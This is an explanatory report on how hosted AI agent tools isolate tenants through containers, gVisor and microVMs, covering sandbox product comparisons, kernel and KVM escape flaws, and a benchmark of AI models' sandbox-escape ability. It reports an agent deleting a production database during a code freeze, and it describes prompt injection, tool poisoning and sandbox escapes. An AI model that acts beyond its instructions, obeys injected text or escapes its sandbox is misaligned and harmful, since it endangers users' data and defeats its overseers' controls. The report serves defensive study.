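# Cloud-hosted tools for AI agents: how shared infrastructure affects isolation, access control and attack surface

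## What does a cloud-hosted agent tool share with other customers?

A hosted agent tool is a program that an AI agent calls over a network and that runs on infrastructure another organisation operates. Common examples are code interpreters, web browsers and connectors to databases or business applications. Providers serve many customers from the same machines, and often from the same running software. Engineers call this multitenancy. Each customer is a tenant, and its data must stay separate from the other tenants' data.

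Customers of a typical hosted tool share the service's entry point, the tool server, the scheduler, the physical processors and the storage system. Each customer usually has its own sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or reach. Most of the remaining separation comes from software that tracks which customer made each request.

### Agents, tool calls and MCP servers

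A large language model on its own only produces text. An agent adds a program that picks structured requests out of that text, carries them out and returns the results. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The program fetches a list of available tools and sends it to the model with the user's task. Each time the model requests a tool, the program calls it and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or when the program stops it, for example after too many calls.

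*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) explains that any tool result can influence the next tool call, because it goes back into the agent's context. The agent also picks its tools and their inputs while it runs, so nobody can review its behaviour in advance as they would review a program's source code.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, is the most widely adopted way to connect agents to tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and it can run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the network. The AI application is responsible for keeping servers separate, and no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. According to the MCP documentation, a local server typically serves a single client (the part of an AI application that holds the connection), while a remote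 server typically serves many.

Many local servers run as sub-processes of the agent and, as Bühler and colleagues point out, inherit its operating-system privileges, so a faulty one can read the user's files and keys. A cloud-hosted server can't reach those files directly, but it shares infrastructure with other customers' servers.

### Kinds of hosted tool

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* runs the Python or shell commands that Claude writes on Anthropic's servers, using a new container for each request unless the application asks to reuse an earlier one. The container has one CPU, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* can reuse a container within a conversation and discards its data after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI calls that container "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", although engineers normally distinguish the two. Processes in a container share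 the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own. The name a vendor gives its sandbox is therefore poor evidence of how customers are isolated from each other.

Longer jobs need a workspace that persists between steps. OpenAI also offers a hosted Linux workspace for each session, where files persist between turns. Outbound network access is on by default, but the customer can switch it off or restrict it to up to 100 named hosts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says sessions on its comparable service, Bedrock AgentCore, end after 15 minutes of inactivity or eight hours in total. InfoQ (2026) reports a newer option that allows sessions of up to 14 days and lets several agents share one host. A long-lived workspace accumulates files, installed packages and sometimes credentials, so an intruder would find more there than in a fresh interpreter.

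A hosted browser lets an agent open pages and fill in forms, so it brings in text that strangers wrote and may hold the user's logged-in sessions. According to AWS's *Session management* documentation, AWS gives each tool session a dedicated microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few emulated devices, and destroys the microVM when the session ends.

Connectors to business applications usually run no customer code, but they have the authority to read or change records in someone's account. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory of connectors. One remote server typically serves many customers, so a mistake in its code can show one customer's records to another even if no sandbox fails.

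### Public, private, hybrid and edge

Sharing is part of the definition of cloud computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources (Mell and Grance, 2011, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*). The provider assigns and reassigns those resources as demand changes, and the customer generally does not know exactly where its work runs.

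Two techniques make the pooling possible. In virtualisation, software called a hypervisor divides one physical machine, the host, into several virtual machines, or guests, that each behave like a separate computer. In orchestration, software such as Kubernetes decides which machine runs each workload, then starts the workload, connects it to the network and stops it.

Mell and Grance's NIST text classifies clouds by who may use them. A public cloud is open to the general public and is located on the provider's premises. A private cloud serves a single organisation, though a third party may own it and it may be located off the organisation's premises. It can still have multiple tenants, because the organisation's business units may need to keep their data separate. A hybrid cloud joins two or more separate clouds with technology that lets data and applications move between them. The text has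 no entry for edge computing, which means running programs at many smaller sites close to the users or devices they serve.

Agent products often fit more than one of these categories. Anthropic's MCP tunnels, a research preview as of July 2026, connect Claude to tool servers inside a company's private network, so one task can use both a public service and a private one. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* describes agents that run on machines in the customer's own AWS account. These agents still run in a public cloud, but their security model differs from that of the microVM service. The July 2026 version of MCP made edge deployment easier because it no longer requires a server to hold a connection open.

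### One tool call, layer by layer

Suppose a sales manager at a retailer uploads a customer spreadsheet and asks an agent which customers have stopped ordering. The retailer uses an agent and a code interpreter hosted in a public cloud. Products differ, and some merge neighbouring steps, but the request passes through roughly the following layers.

The agent service receives the request and runs the loop on servers shared by many customers, who usually share the model too. A login and a session identifier separate the retailer's conversation from other customers' conversations, but the customer may be responsible for matching logins to sessions. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the customer's software must record which user owns each session, because AgentCore does not enforce this. If the retailer's software mixes up two identifiers, one employee ends up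 in another's session even though the microVM is working as designed.

The model reads the column headings, writes a short Python script and requests the code interpreter. That request goes to a gateway, a shared entry point that checks each caller's credentials and applies rules about who may call which tool. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the current protocol puts the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can decide without reading the message body. AWS notes that the gateway's controls protect nothing if a caller can reach the runtime directly. HKU SPACE's *How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore*, a reposted AWS article, compares two designs for tenants who share one runtime. In one, only application code separates the tenants. In the other, a gateway enforces tenant boundaries on every tool call before the tool's code runs.

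Behind the gateway, the tool server receives the script and a reference to the file. The same server processes may handle every tenant's calls, and any copy of the server can receive any request. The protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls issues a handle, which the model passes back with the next call. The server then has to check that the handle belongs to the tenant presenting it. *Securing the Agent* (2026) measured similar server-side checks for document search on shared infrastructure. Filtering by access attributes eliminated leakage between tenants and added about 19 milliseconds to each search. The check runs outside the model, so it holds even when prompt injection has misled the model. The result covers only search, and a code interpreter can fail in more ways.

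The orchestrator finds a machine with room and starts a sandbox there, or assigns one it started earlier to save time. The retailer cannot choose which other tenants share that machine. All tenants depend on the orchestrator's scheduler and its record of what runs where. Access rules stop a workload from sending commands to the orchestrator, and network rules stop it from contacting other tenants' workloads.

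The spreadsheet and the script sit in a sandbox with its own memory and file system, but little separates the contents of the sandbox from each other. AgentCore stores file permissions on its persistent file systems but does not enforce them, and any code in the microVM can obtain the credentials of the role the agent runs under. If a consultancy put two clients' spreadsheets in the same sandbox, the sandbox would not isolate one from the other.

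When the script opens the spreadsheet, it makes a system call, a request to an operating-system kernel. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles that call along with those from other customers' containers, so a single kernel flaw can be enough to let code escape its container. A user-space kernel handles most calls itself, and a microVM runs its own kernel, so code in either has less access to the host's kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, a user-space kernel. Much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers instead.

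Customers can also share the processor beneath the kernel. A sandbox with one CPU and 5 GiB of memory uses only a small part of a modern server, and other customers' work can fill the rest. Hardware memory protection stops one virtual machine from reading another's memory directly, but the two may still compete for the same caches and circuits, and timing differences can reveal something about what the other is doing.

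Storage holds files such as the uploaded spreadsheet and the finished chart, and it often lasts longer than the sandbox. Customers share the storage service, which uses labels to keep their data separate. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models through one interface, ties containers to a customer's workspace, so two workspaces can use the same container name without having access to each other's files. Its shell and bash tools run in separate computing environments but share saved files when the container name is the same. A sandbox can also persist after its work stops. Anthropic saves the state of an idle container after about five minutes and can restore it for 30 days.

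The sandbox, kernel and processor keep tenants apart by confining the code they run. The agent service, gateway, tool server and storage system do so mostly by matching each request to the right tenant, so a mistake there can expose data even if no code escapes its sandbox. AWS divides responsibility along similar lines. It handles microVM isolation and patches the operating-system kernel, while the customer is responsible for the agent's code, setting access rules, mapping sessions to users and preventing prompt injection.

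### Five sources of harm

Published threat models categorise the dangers differently. Podala Narasimha lists injected content, malicious tool servers, hostile code produced by either, insiders with few privileges, and model error, but assumes that the orchestrator's control plane can be trusted. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) separates attacks through hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that cause harm. A threat model for tools on shared infrastructure must also include other tenants and the cloud operator, which gives five sources of danger: a malicious tenant, an agent misled by prompt injection, an agent that exceeds its instructions unprompted, a malicious or compromised tool, and a compromised cloud operator.

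A malicious tenant opens an ordinary account, receives a sandbox and tries to reach the retailer's data from it, either by escaping the sandbox or by tricking a shared service. This attacker has no permission to access the retailer's files, so the main defence is the isolation between tenants.

An attacker doesn't need an account to use prompt injection. Suppose the spreadsheet has a comments column that the retailer's customers filled in through a web form, and one comment contains instructions addressed to the agent. If the model follows them, the agent acts for the attacker with the retailer's permissions. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls this agent hijacking. It can happen even when the isolation between tenants is intact, because the attacker's script runs in the retailer's sandbox, on the retailer's file.

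Agents can also exceed their instructions without an attacker's involvement. NIST includes harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs" among the risks specific to agents. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a live production database at Replit, a software development platform, during a code freeze, when no changes should have been made. The agent had access to the database and mishandled empty inputs. If the retailer's agent has permission to edit the customer database, it might merge or delete records that the manager only wanted it to count.

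The tool itself may be malicious from the start or become so later. A model reads a tool's description to decide when to call it, and an attacker can hide instructions there, a technique called tool poisoning. In a rug pull, the tool's operator waits until users trust it and then changes the description. If the tool runs on a remote server, the operator can do this without touching anything on the customer's side. The security firm Koi.ai found 824 harmful or unauthorised add-ons among about 10,700, or nearly 8 per cent, on ClawHub, an open marketplace for agent add-ons, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). This rate is weak evidence about the directories that large providers curate, but the count shows that attackers already publish such tools in quantity.

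A rogue cloud administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's access, can bypass all these barriers because the operator's software creates the sandboxes and can ordinarily read their memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes that the customer does not trust the cloud, and proposes running agents in hardware-protected environments with attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running inside.

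Defences against one of these sources can be useless against another. A flawless microVM stops the malicious tenant, but a hijacked agent can still send the spreadsheet out over a connection that the retailer allowed.

### Running unreviewed code is the service

An attacker usually starts outside an ordinary web application and must first find a flaw that lets them run code on its server. Much conventional defence aims to prevent that step. A hosted code interpreter, however, is built to run code for anyone with access. Marchand and colleagues write that code execution in agent deployments is "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation". The remaining question is whether the agent can escape its sandbox.

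Agent tools change more for honest tenants than for malicious ones. Cloud companies have rented machines to strangers for years, and Mell and Grance's category of infrastructure as a service already lets customers run arbitrary software, so a malicious tenant gains little from agent tools that it could not rent before. A company that rents a virtual machine generally chooses the programs on it. But the retailer's sales manager neither wrote nor read the Python script, which depends on everything in the model's context, including the comments column. A stranger with no account or stolen password may therefore influence code that runs beside the retailer's data. Podala Narasimha recommends assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker full control of the agent's tool choices, and enforcing limits outside the model on what the agent can reach.

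## How do containers, user-space kernels and microVMs separate tool runs?

Sandbox designs differ mainly in which kernel handles a tool's system calls. A container passes them to the host's kernel, gVisor handles them in a user-space kernel, and a microVM handles them in a separate guest kernel. Language-level isolation gives the tool's code no direct way to make them.

Tracing one read of the retailer's spreadsheet through each design shows which software separates the Python script from other customers' data. An attacker inside the sandbox would have to defeat the same software to reach that data.

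### Containers

In a container, the script's call goes directly to the host's kernel. The kernel finds the file in the container's directory tree and returns its contents from disk or from the page cache, which holds recently used file data in memory. Only the shared kernel's rules prevent the script from accessing another customer's files.

Linux enforces those rules with four main mechanisms. Namespaces give a group of processes its own set of names for files, users, processes and network interfaces. The script can't open another customer's file because no path in its namespace leads to it. Control groups (cgroups) limit the processor time and memory the group can use, which stops a runaway script from slowing other containers. Capabilities split the administrator's powers into separate permissions, and a well-configured container has few of them. Seccomp filters specify which system calls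 a process may make, and with which arguments.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), AWS's account of its microVM software, describes the seccomp filter, which restricts system calls, as the most important security boundary in a container. A stricter filter gives more protection but breaks programs that need the blocked calls. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needs 224. A code interpreter has to run whatever script the model writes, so its operator can't fit the filter to one program. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted 361 calls that Docker's default filter allows unconditionally.

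Even a loose filter helps, because kernel flaws concentrate in rarely used code. Agache and colleagues cite research showing that only 3 per cent of kernel bugs were in frequently used code paths.

To escape from a container, an attacker needs a flaw in the host's kernel that an allowed system call can reach, or a flaw in the runtime, the program that sets the container up. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes a containerized workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". But containers have no kernel of their own to boot or keep in memory, so a cloud service can start one in milliseconds, and most Linux programs run in them unchanged.

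### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, intercepts the script's call before the host's kernel can carry it out. In its default mode, Systrap, a seccomp filter traps each call and hands it to a process called the Sentry. The Sentry is an ordinary program from the host's point of view, but it does a kernel's work for the sandbox. It has its own process table, memory management, file systems and network stack, all written from scratch in the Go language. If the script requests its process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and the host's kernel takes no part.

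Reading the spreadsheet does require the host. A companion process called the Gofer manages the container's files and gives the Sentry a descriptor, a handle to a file that is already open. The Sentry makes its own read call on that descriptor and passes the data to the script. An operator can choose a stricter setup, in which the Gofer performs every file operation, or a looser one called directfs, in which the Sentry can open files itself.

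The script therefore never chooses the arguments of a call to the host. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, kernel exploits often depend on crafted arguments, or on several threads racing to hit the same code at the right moment. Attackers exploited Dirty COW, a well-known Linux flaw, through such a race. Under gVisor, these arguments and races reach the Sentry's code, which is unlikely to contain the same bug as Linux.

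To reach the host, an attacker would have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel using the few calls that the Sentry's own filter permits. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs. But gVisor can't help if a flaw in the software that starts containers lets one start without it. It also doesn't always give sandboxes private copies of the host's files. According to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), sandboxes launched from the same image may share cached file data, which creates a side channel.

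Intercepting a system call in gVisor took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native Linux call, according to a post about its use at the payments company Ant (gVisor, 2021). That measurement predates Systrap, which *Releasing Systrap* (gVisor, 2023) introduced as a faster replacement for the previous default interception method. Many other published figures are also out of date. When Junior (2026) asked in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* why new disk tests didn't match the official ones, Zach Koopmans of the gVisor project replied that the guide was about six years old and predated Systrap.

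*Caging the Agents* (2026) gives more recent numbers from a healthcare deployment that runs agents under gVisor. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and sequential file reads had an overhead of roughly 20 to 40 per cent. Neither delay mattered much, because the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. gVisor doesn't slow pure computation in this way, because those instructions run directly on the processor. gVisor's *Production guide* warns that databases and other programs that constantly use the disk or network will slow down.

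gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of a sandbox's start-up time to Docker rather than to gVisor. The memory cost is a small fixed amount per sandbox, plus some that grows with the number of open files and connections. Unlike most virtual machines, a gVisor sandbox needs no block of memory set aside in advance.

The main limit is compatibility, because programs in the sandbox can't use kernel features that the Sentry doesn't implement. One example is io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data. A program that depends on it will fail or fall back to something slower. But attackers can't use io_uring either, and it has a history of serious kernel flaws.

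### MicroVMs

In a microVM, the processor helps confine the guest kernel. A kernel normally uses page tables to decide which physical memory each program can reach. In a virtual machine, the processor also applies a second set of page tables, controlled by the host, to every address the guest kernel uses. Even an attacker who controls the guest kernel can't reach memory that the host hasn't assigned to the virtual machine. On Linux hosts, a kernel component called KVM manages these tables and takes over whenever the guest does something that needs the host.

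When the script opens and reads the spreadsheet, the guest kernel handles the system calls. If the data is already in the guest's page cache, the guest kernel returns it without a disk request. Otherwise, it identifies the disk blocks it needs and puts a request in a queue in shared memory. KVM then notifies Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), which is the host process that emulates the guest's devices. Firecracker reads the blocks from a file on the host and places them in the guest's memory.

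When a Firecracker guest reads or writes its disk, the request it sends to the host contains block numbers but no paths or file names. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complex, and sharing one with the guest would expose much more of the host's kernel. Firecracker's disk emulation code had about 1,400 lines in 2020.

Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code in total, while QEMU, the usual virtual machine monitor on Linux, had more than 1.4 million. QEMU can emulate over 40 devices, while Firecracker offered a network card, disks, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. Both also depend on KVM, which had 120,000 lines of its own.

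Before the guest boots, a program called the jailer confines the Firecracker process. It gives the process a nearly empty directory tree and separate namespaces, removes its privileges and applies a seccomp filter. These mechanisms, which form a container's main boundary, serve as a second barrier here. The filter in the 2020 paper permitted 24 system calls, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 55 in the version that the sandbox product e2b uses.

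AWS treats the guest kernel as untrusted, so an attacker who takes it over is still inside the sandbox. To get out, the attacker would have to exploit a flaw in Firecracker or KVM. Exploiting Firecracker would still leave the attacker in the jail, and escaping that requires another weakness in the jail or the host's kernel. A KVM flaw could be enough on its own, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

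Engineers disagree about how much safer microVMs are than gVisor. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents, argues that code in a microVM can't reach the host's kernel. That is true of direct calls, but gVisor's *Security Model* points out that a guest's disk read can still cause the VMM to make a read call on the host, much as the Sentry does. It adds that device emulation can be more complex than a simple system call, so virtualisation hardware doesn't guarantee better security. Firecracker emulates only a few devices, which answers much of that objection. gVisor can also use KVM to intercept calls, and its *Platform Guide* notes that this mode has no virtual hardware layer.

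According to Agache and colleagues, a Firecracker microVM reaches application code in under 125 milliseconds, and one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. The speed depends on a stripped-down guest kernel. The standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel added 900 milliseconds, and a network interface added about 20. AWS considered even 125 milliseconds too slow when a customer is waiting, so it keeps a few microVMs already booted.

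In AWS's tests, Firecracker used about 3 MB of extra memory per virtual machine, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor, a related virtual machine monitor, and 131 MB for QEMU. These figures exclude the guest kernel, which uses part of the memory assigned to the virtual machine. In 2020, a Firecracker guest could make only about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, a limit the developers expected to fix.

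The only Linux programs AWS found that failed in a microVM were those with special hardware requirements. Firecracker could not boot Windows without significant changes, and its developers had removed support for USB and graphics processors. The 2020 version also lacked PCI, the standard way of connecting devices to a computer. Firecracker has since added PCI support, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov list a serious 2026 flaw in the PCI code.

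### Language-level isolation

A sandbox can also rely on the software that runs a programming language. V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, can divide one process into many isolates, each with its own memory for JavaScript objects. A script in an isolate can't make system calls. To read the spreadsheet, it would call a function supplied by the surrounding program, which would check the request and then read the file from the host. If the operator supplies no such function, the script can't open files.

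WebAssembly applies a similar idea to programs compiled from languages such as C and Rust. The compiled program gets its own block of memory, and the runtime keeps every memory access inside that block. The program can call only the outside functions that its host program provides.

When customers' scripts share a process, the language engine keeps them apart. If a flaw in V8 lets a script read memory outside its isolate, the script may reach the data of every other customer in that process. An operator can reduce the damage by giving each customer a separate process, as Chromium does for websites, so that an attacker must also get past the operating system's restrictions on that process. Agache and colleagues write that running several workloads in one process also makes side-channel attacks such as Spectre harder to resist.

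Isolates start without booting a kernel or creating a new process, so they suit services that run many small scripts. But AWS rejected this approach for Lambda, its service for running short programs, because customers can upload any Linux program and a language engine can't run them all. Code interpreters face the same difficulty because popular Python data libraries contain compiled C code, which needs a separate build to run in a WebAssembly sandbox.

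### What the agent platforms use

AWS uses Firecracker to run customers' code in Lambda and in Fargate, its container service. AgentCore's tool sessions also run in microVMs. *SideKernel* reports that E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial sandbox services for agents, use Firecracker as well. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a research system for running agents, uses it because each job can have its own virtual machine without a long wait.

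The names Anthropic and OpenAI give their code environments don't identify the isolation design. A container can run under gVisor, and the open-source project Kata Containers puts each container inside a small virtual machine. To learn what an attacker would have to defeat, a customer needs to know which kernel handles the tool's system calls and which virtual machine monitor, if any, runs beneath it.

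Sharing the host's kernel gives weaker isolation, but *SideKernel* notes that many sandboxes sold for coding agents still do it. Some of these run on the user's computer, where the main concern is protecting the user's files rather than other customers' data. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, for example, uses the operating system's own restrictions to confine a local agent and a proxy to filter its network traffic.

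Providers can also use different designs at different boundaries. In Lambda's first version, each customer's functions ran in containers that shared a virtual machine, but no two customers shared one. A kernel flaw might have exposed a customer's functions to each other, but an attacker would still have needed to break out of the virtual machine to reach another customer. AWS replaced that system partly because it was hard to pack work efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines.

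### Five sandbox products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on a single physical server, each with its default settings. They examined six properties:

- how much of the host's kernel the product exposes
- what code in the sandbox can learn about the host
- which extra protections an operator can add
- how many flaws researchers have published
- how quickly the product adopts fixes
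- whether developers test the engine with fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of malformed inputs

They gave no overall score, because operators have different priorities.

The study assumes that one organisation runs untrusted code on its own machines. It excludes side channels, attacks between tenants and attacks on the control plane. Its results therefore cover the barrier between a sandbox and its host, but not how well a hosted service keeps its customers apart.

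The table gives the main measurements as of May 2026. An engine is the underlying software that provides the isolation.

| Product | Engine | Different host system calls under the heavy workload | System calls the engine's filter permits | Risky kernel features reachable, out of 14 | Host details leaked in 28 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 8 | Filter present, size unknown | 12 | 1 |
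| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor (user-space kernel) | 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
| daytona | runc (container) | 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 |

For the heavy workload, Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a Python script 100 times, using two data libraries, and recorded the engine's calls to the host's kernel. The microVM products made few kinds of call because their guest kernels handled most of the script's requests. The total number of calls varied even more than the number of kinds, from about 2,700 for arrakis to 1.3 million for gVisor. The researchers warn against treating these totals as a measure of security, because the totals mostly reflect where the recording tool was attached.

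The counts describe normal behaviour, whereas the filter limits what an attacker could do after taking over the engine. During the test, microsandbox's engine made only 25 kinds of host call, but without a filter, a compromised engine could try any call the host's kernel offers. Firecracker's filter would block all but 55. On arrakis, 32 of the engine's 33 threads had a filter, but the researchers couldn't determine how many calls it permits.

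The researchers tested from inside the sandbox for 14 kernel features that have each played a part in past attacks, such as io_uring and the ability to mount a file system. gVisor did best, partly because the Sentry doesn't implement several of them. Arrakis did worst despite making the fewest kinds of host call. Its default image lets programs in the guest use KVM, so they could probably create virtual machines. The researchers confirmed that KVM responded to harmless queries but didn't try to create a virtual machine.

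A feature is reachable if a request for it gets to the kernel code that handles it. An attack also needs an unpatched flaw in that code, and its effect depends on whether the kernel belongs to the host or a guest. Microsandbox and daytona both scored 11, but daytona's sandboxes use the host's kernel, so a successful exploit could compromise the host directly. In microsandbox, the same exploit would compromise the guest kernel and leave the attacker inside the virtual machine.

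The way e2b configures its guest is a more likely cause of its relatively low score than Firecracker's filter, the explanation Andronchik and Lokhmakov give. The filter restricts the Firecracker process on the host and has no effect on calls from a program to its guest kernel.

The designs differed more clearly in the leak tests. Code in a daytona sandbox could read ten kinds of information about the host, including the serial numbers of its disks. If a shared service leaked these serial numbers, an attacker with several sandboxes could use them to tell which ones were on the same machine. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and model name, and arrakis revealed the processor model.

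Some of daytona's weaknesses come from the product rather than from containers in general. It starts every container in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off the default seccomp filter and AppArmor, another Linux protection. The operator can't restore them without changing daytona's source code. Because of this and a related omission, the operator can't use five of the seven extra protections in the study.

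### Published flaws and late fixes

A product with no published flaws may have had little scrutiny. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the flaws published in the two years to May 2026: four in runc, three in gVisor, two each in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and none in libkrun. They refused to rank libkrun on this record because they found no public fuzzing or academic study of it.

The other counts also need careful interpretation, because public fuzzing differs between the projects. gVisor has a public fuzzer that runs continuously, which helps its developers find and fix flaws before anyone publishes them. Firecracker's public repository has no fuzzer, although AWS may well run one privately. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its public build system only checks that they compile. One of these programs covers the disk code where an outside researcher found a serious flaw by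 hand in 2026.

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period, far more than all the engines combined. Many would not help an attacker in a sandbox. But a container exposes the host to any flaw that an allowed system call can trigger, while a microVM exposes mainly its guest kernel.

Even a well-tested engine leaves users exposed to a known flaw until the product built on it installs the fix. Runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. The products took anywhere from 0 to more than 471 days to adopt new engine versions. gVisor had no delay because users of its regular releases get the engine directly. Daytona's default installation was also up to date because it takes runc from a current version of Docker. Arrakis had stayed on the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025 and missed 12 releases, two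 of which fixed serious flaws.

The type of sandbox therefore didn't predict how up to date its security fixes were. Daytona had the weakest isolation in the study but current fixes, while arrakis used virtual machines with known vulnerabilities. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report a delay of 399 days for the self-hosted version of e2b. That figure looks unreliable, because the Firecracker version they name appears to have been released after the date they give for its adoption. Their finding that e2b's default version had lacked the fix for a serious Firecracker flaw for at least 44 days doesn't depend on that date.

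gVisor's approach to disclosure creates a different risk. In four recent cases, its developers released the fix between 165 and 458 days before the flaw appeared in the public catalogue. Anyone who installed new versions regularly had protection long before the announcement. An operator who waited for a published warning before updating would have stayed exposed for months without knowing it.

AWS updates Lambda by replacing the whole system image on each host, then checking that the patch has reached every machine, according to Agache and colleagues. Customers of a hosted service usually can't check this themselves. E2B doesn't publish which Firecracker version its cloud service runs, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov could assess only the version that customers install on their own machines.

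## How often do these boundaries fail, and can AI models break them?

Researchers published ways to escape both containers and virtual machines several times between November 2025 and November 2026, and AI models did much of the work on some of the latest escapes. The evidence supports the common advice that containers are too weak for untrusted agent code. But microVMs still rely on the host's kernel, and researchers have broken out through that kernel too, so the common advice that microVMs are enough is too optimistic.

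According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers a hypervisor the minimum for isolating untrusted code and recommends adding a container inside the virtual machine. Vercel (2026), which sells sandboxes to software developers, calls microVMs the standard way to run untrusted code for agents.

### Flaws in runc and the shared kernel

Runc is the program that sets up containers for Docker and many Kubernetes systems. In *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) disclosed three flaws that could each let an attacker escape from a container to the host. The disclosure came on 5 November 2025, 20 days after Sarai warned the companies that distribute runc. When runc prepares a container, it covers sensitive kernel files so that programs inside can't change them. An attacker who interfered with this step could make runc expose some of them instead.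 Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces one of the three flaws to an incomplete fix for a flaw from 2019.

CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) rates two of the flaws 7.3 out of 10 for severity. Clark's *New runc vulnerabilities allow container escape* explains that to exploit the flaws, an attacker must be able to start containers and choose which files are attached to them. A script in a code interpreter that is already running usually can't do that. The danger is greater for a service that builds or starts containers from images its customers supply. OSV's *CVE-2025-52565* lists corrected versions in three release lines, so operators could install a fix without a major upgrade.

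Flaws in the shared kernel were reported more often. On 13 May 2026, AlmaLinux (2026), a free Linux distribution, reported Fragnesia, a flaw that lets an ordinary user become the machine's administrator, less than a week after a similar flaw called Dirty Frag. Two days later, AlmaLinux said its volunteers had tested four kernel rebuilds in two weeks. In June, it reported a flaw in the kernel's networking code that let an unprivileged user inside a container take full control of the host. Among AlmaLinux's releases, only version 10 and its preview edition had this flaw.

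Copy Fail, another kernel flaw, affected other tenants more directly. Containers on one host share the kernel's page cache. According to E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail*, an unprivileged program could alter a few bytes of a cached file, and the change would reach every other tenant on the host. The copy on disk stayed intact, so examining the disk would not reveal the change. Each microVM has its own kernel and page cache, so the altered data stays inside one guest. E2B sells microVM sandboxes and has an interest in this comparison, but its reasoning follows from the design.

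### Januscape and other KVM escapes

In July 2026, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in KVM called Januscape. *Januscape and Bad Epoll* (Lukoshko, 2026) traces it to a code change from August 2010, so it went unnoticed for about 16 years. An attacker who controlled a virtual machine on an Intel or AMD host could use the flaw to run commands on the host as administrator, or to crash the host and stop every other tenant's work. On some Linux distributions, an ordinary user could also exploit it to become administrator without starting a virtual machine.

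Januscape affected the page tables that confine a guest to its own memory. When a guest runs its own virtual machines (nested virtualisation), KVM has to maintain extra page tables in software. OSV's *ALSA-2026:36957* (2026), an AlmaLinux security notice, describes the flaw as a use-after-free in this code. The kernel kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, which can let an attacker control what the kernel reads there.

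Lukoshko writes that the Januscape vulnerability affected nearly all cloud hosts. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, limits the problem to nested virtualisation. If Arnold is right, providers that don't let guests create their own virtual machines should have been less exposed. The flaw shows why it matters that arrakis, a sandbox product Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, made KVM available inside its guests by default.

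According to Arnold, a published demonstration could crash a host from inside a guest, and some reports claimed that a full escape program also existed. UW–Madison knew of no real attacks, according to its *Cybersecurity Announcement*. Google paid $250,000 for the discovery of the Linux vulnerability (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026).

Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher who found Januscape, had already reported ITScape, a related escape on ARM processors. In August, Kim published a third KVM escape, which an administrator inside a guest could use to take over the whole host. Fikar's *Zapscape* traces this escape to a code change from 2020.

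These disclosures don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many hosts attackers broke into through such flaws before anyone reported them. A burst of reports may only mean that more people are looking. Januscape, Zapscape and Copy Fail had all been in the kernel for at least six years, so researchers in 2026 were finding old weaknesses and the boundaries were not getting weaker. Large rewards encouraged this research, and AI increasingly helped with it.

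### SandboxEscapeBench

Turning a known flaw into a working escape has usually required specialist skill. Marchand and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built SandboxEscapeBench to test whether AI models have that skill. Each of its 18 tasks has a known weakness that the researchers deliberately left in place. Four are in the orchestrator, eight in the container software or its settings, and six in the kernel.

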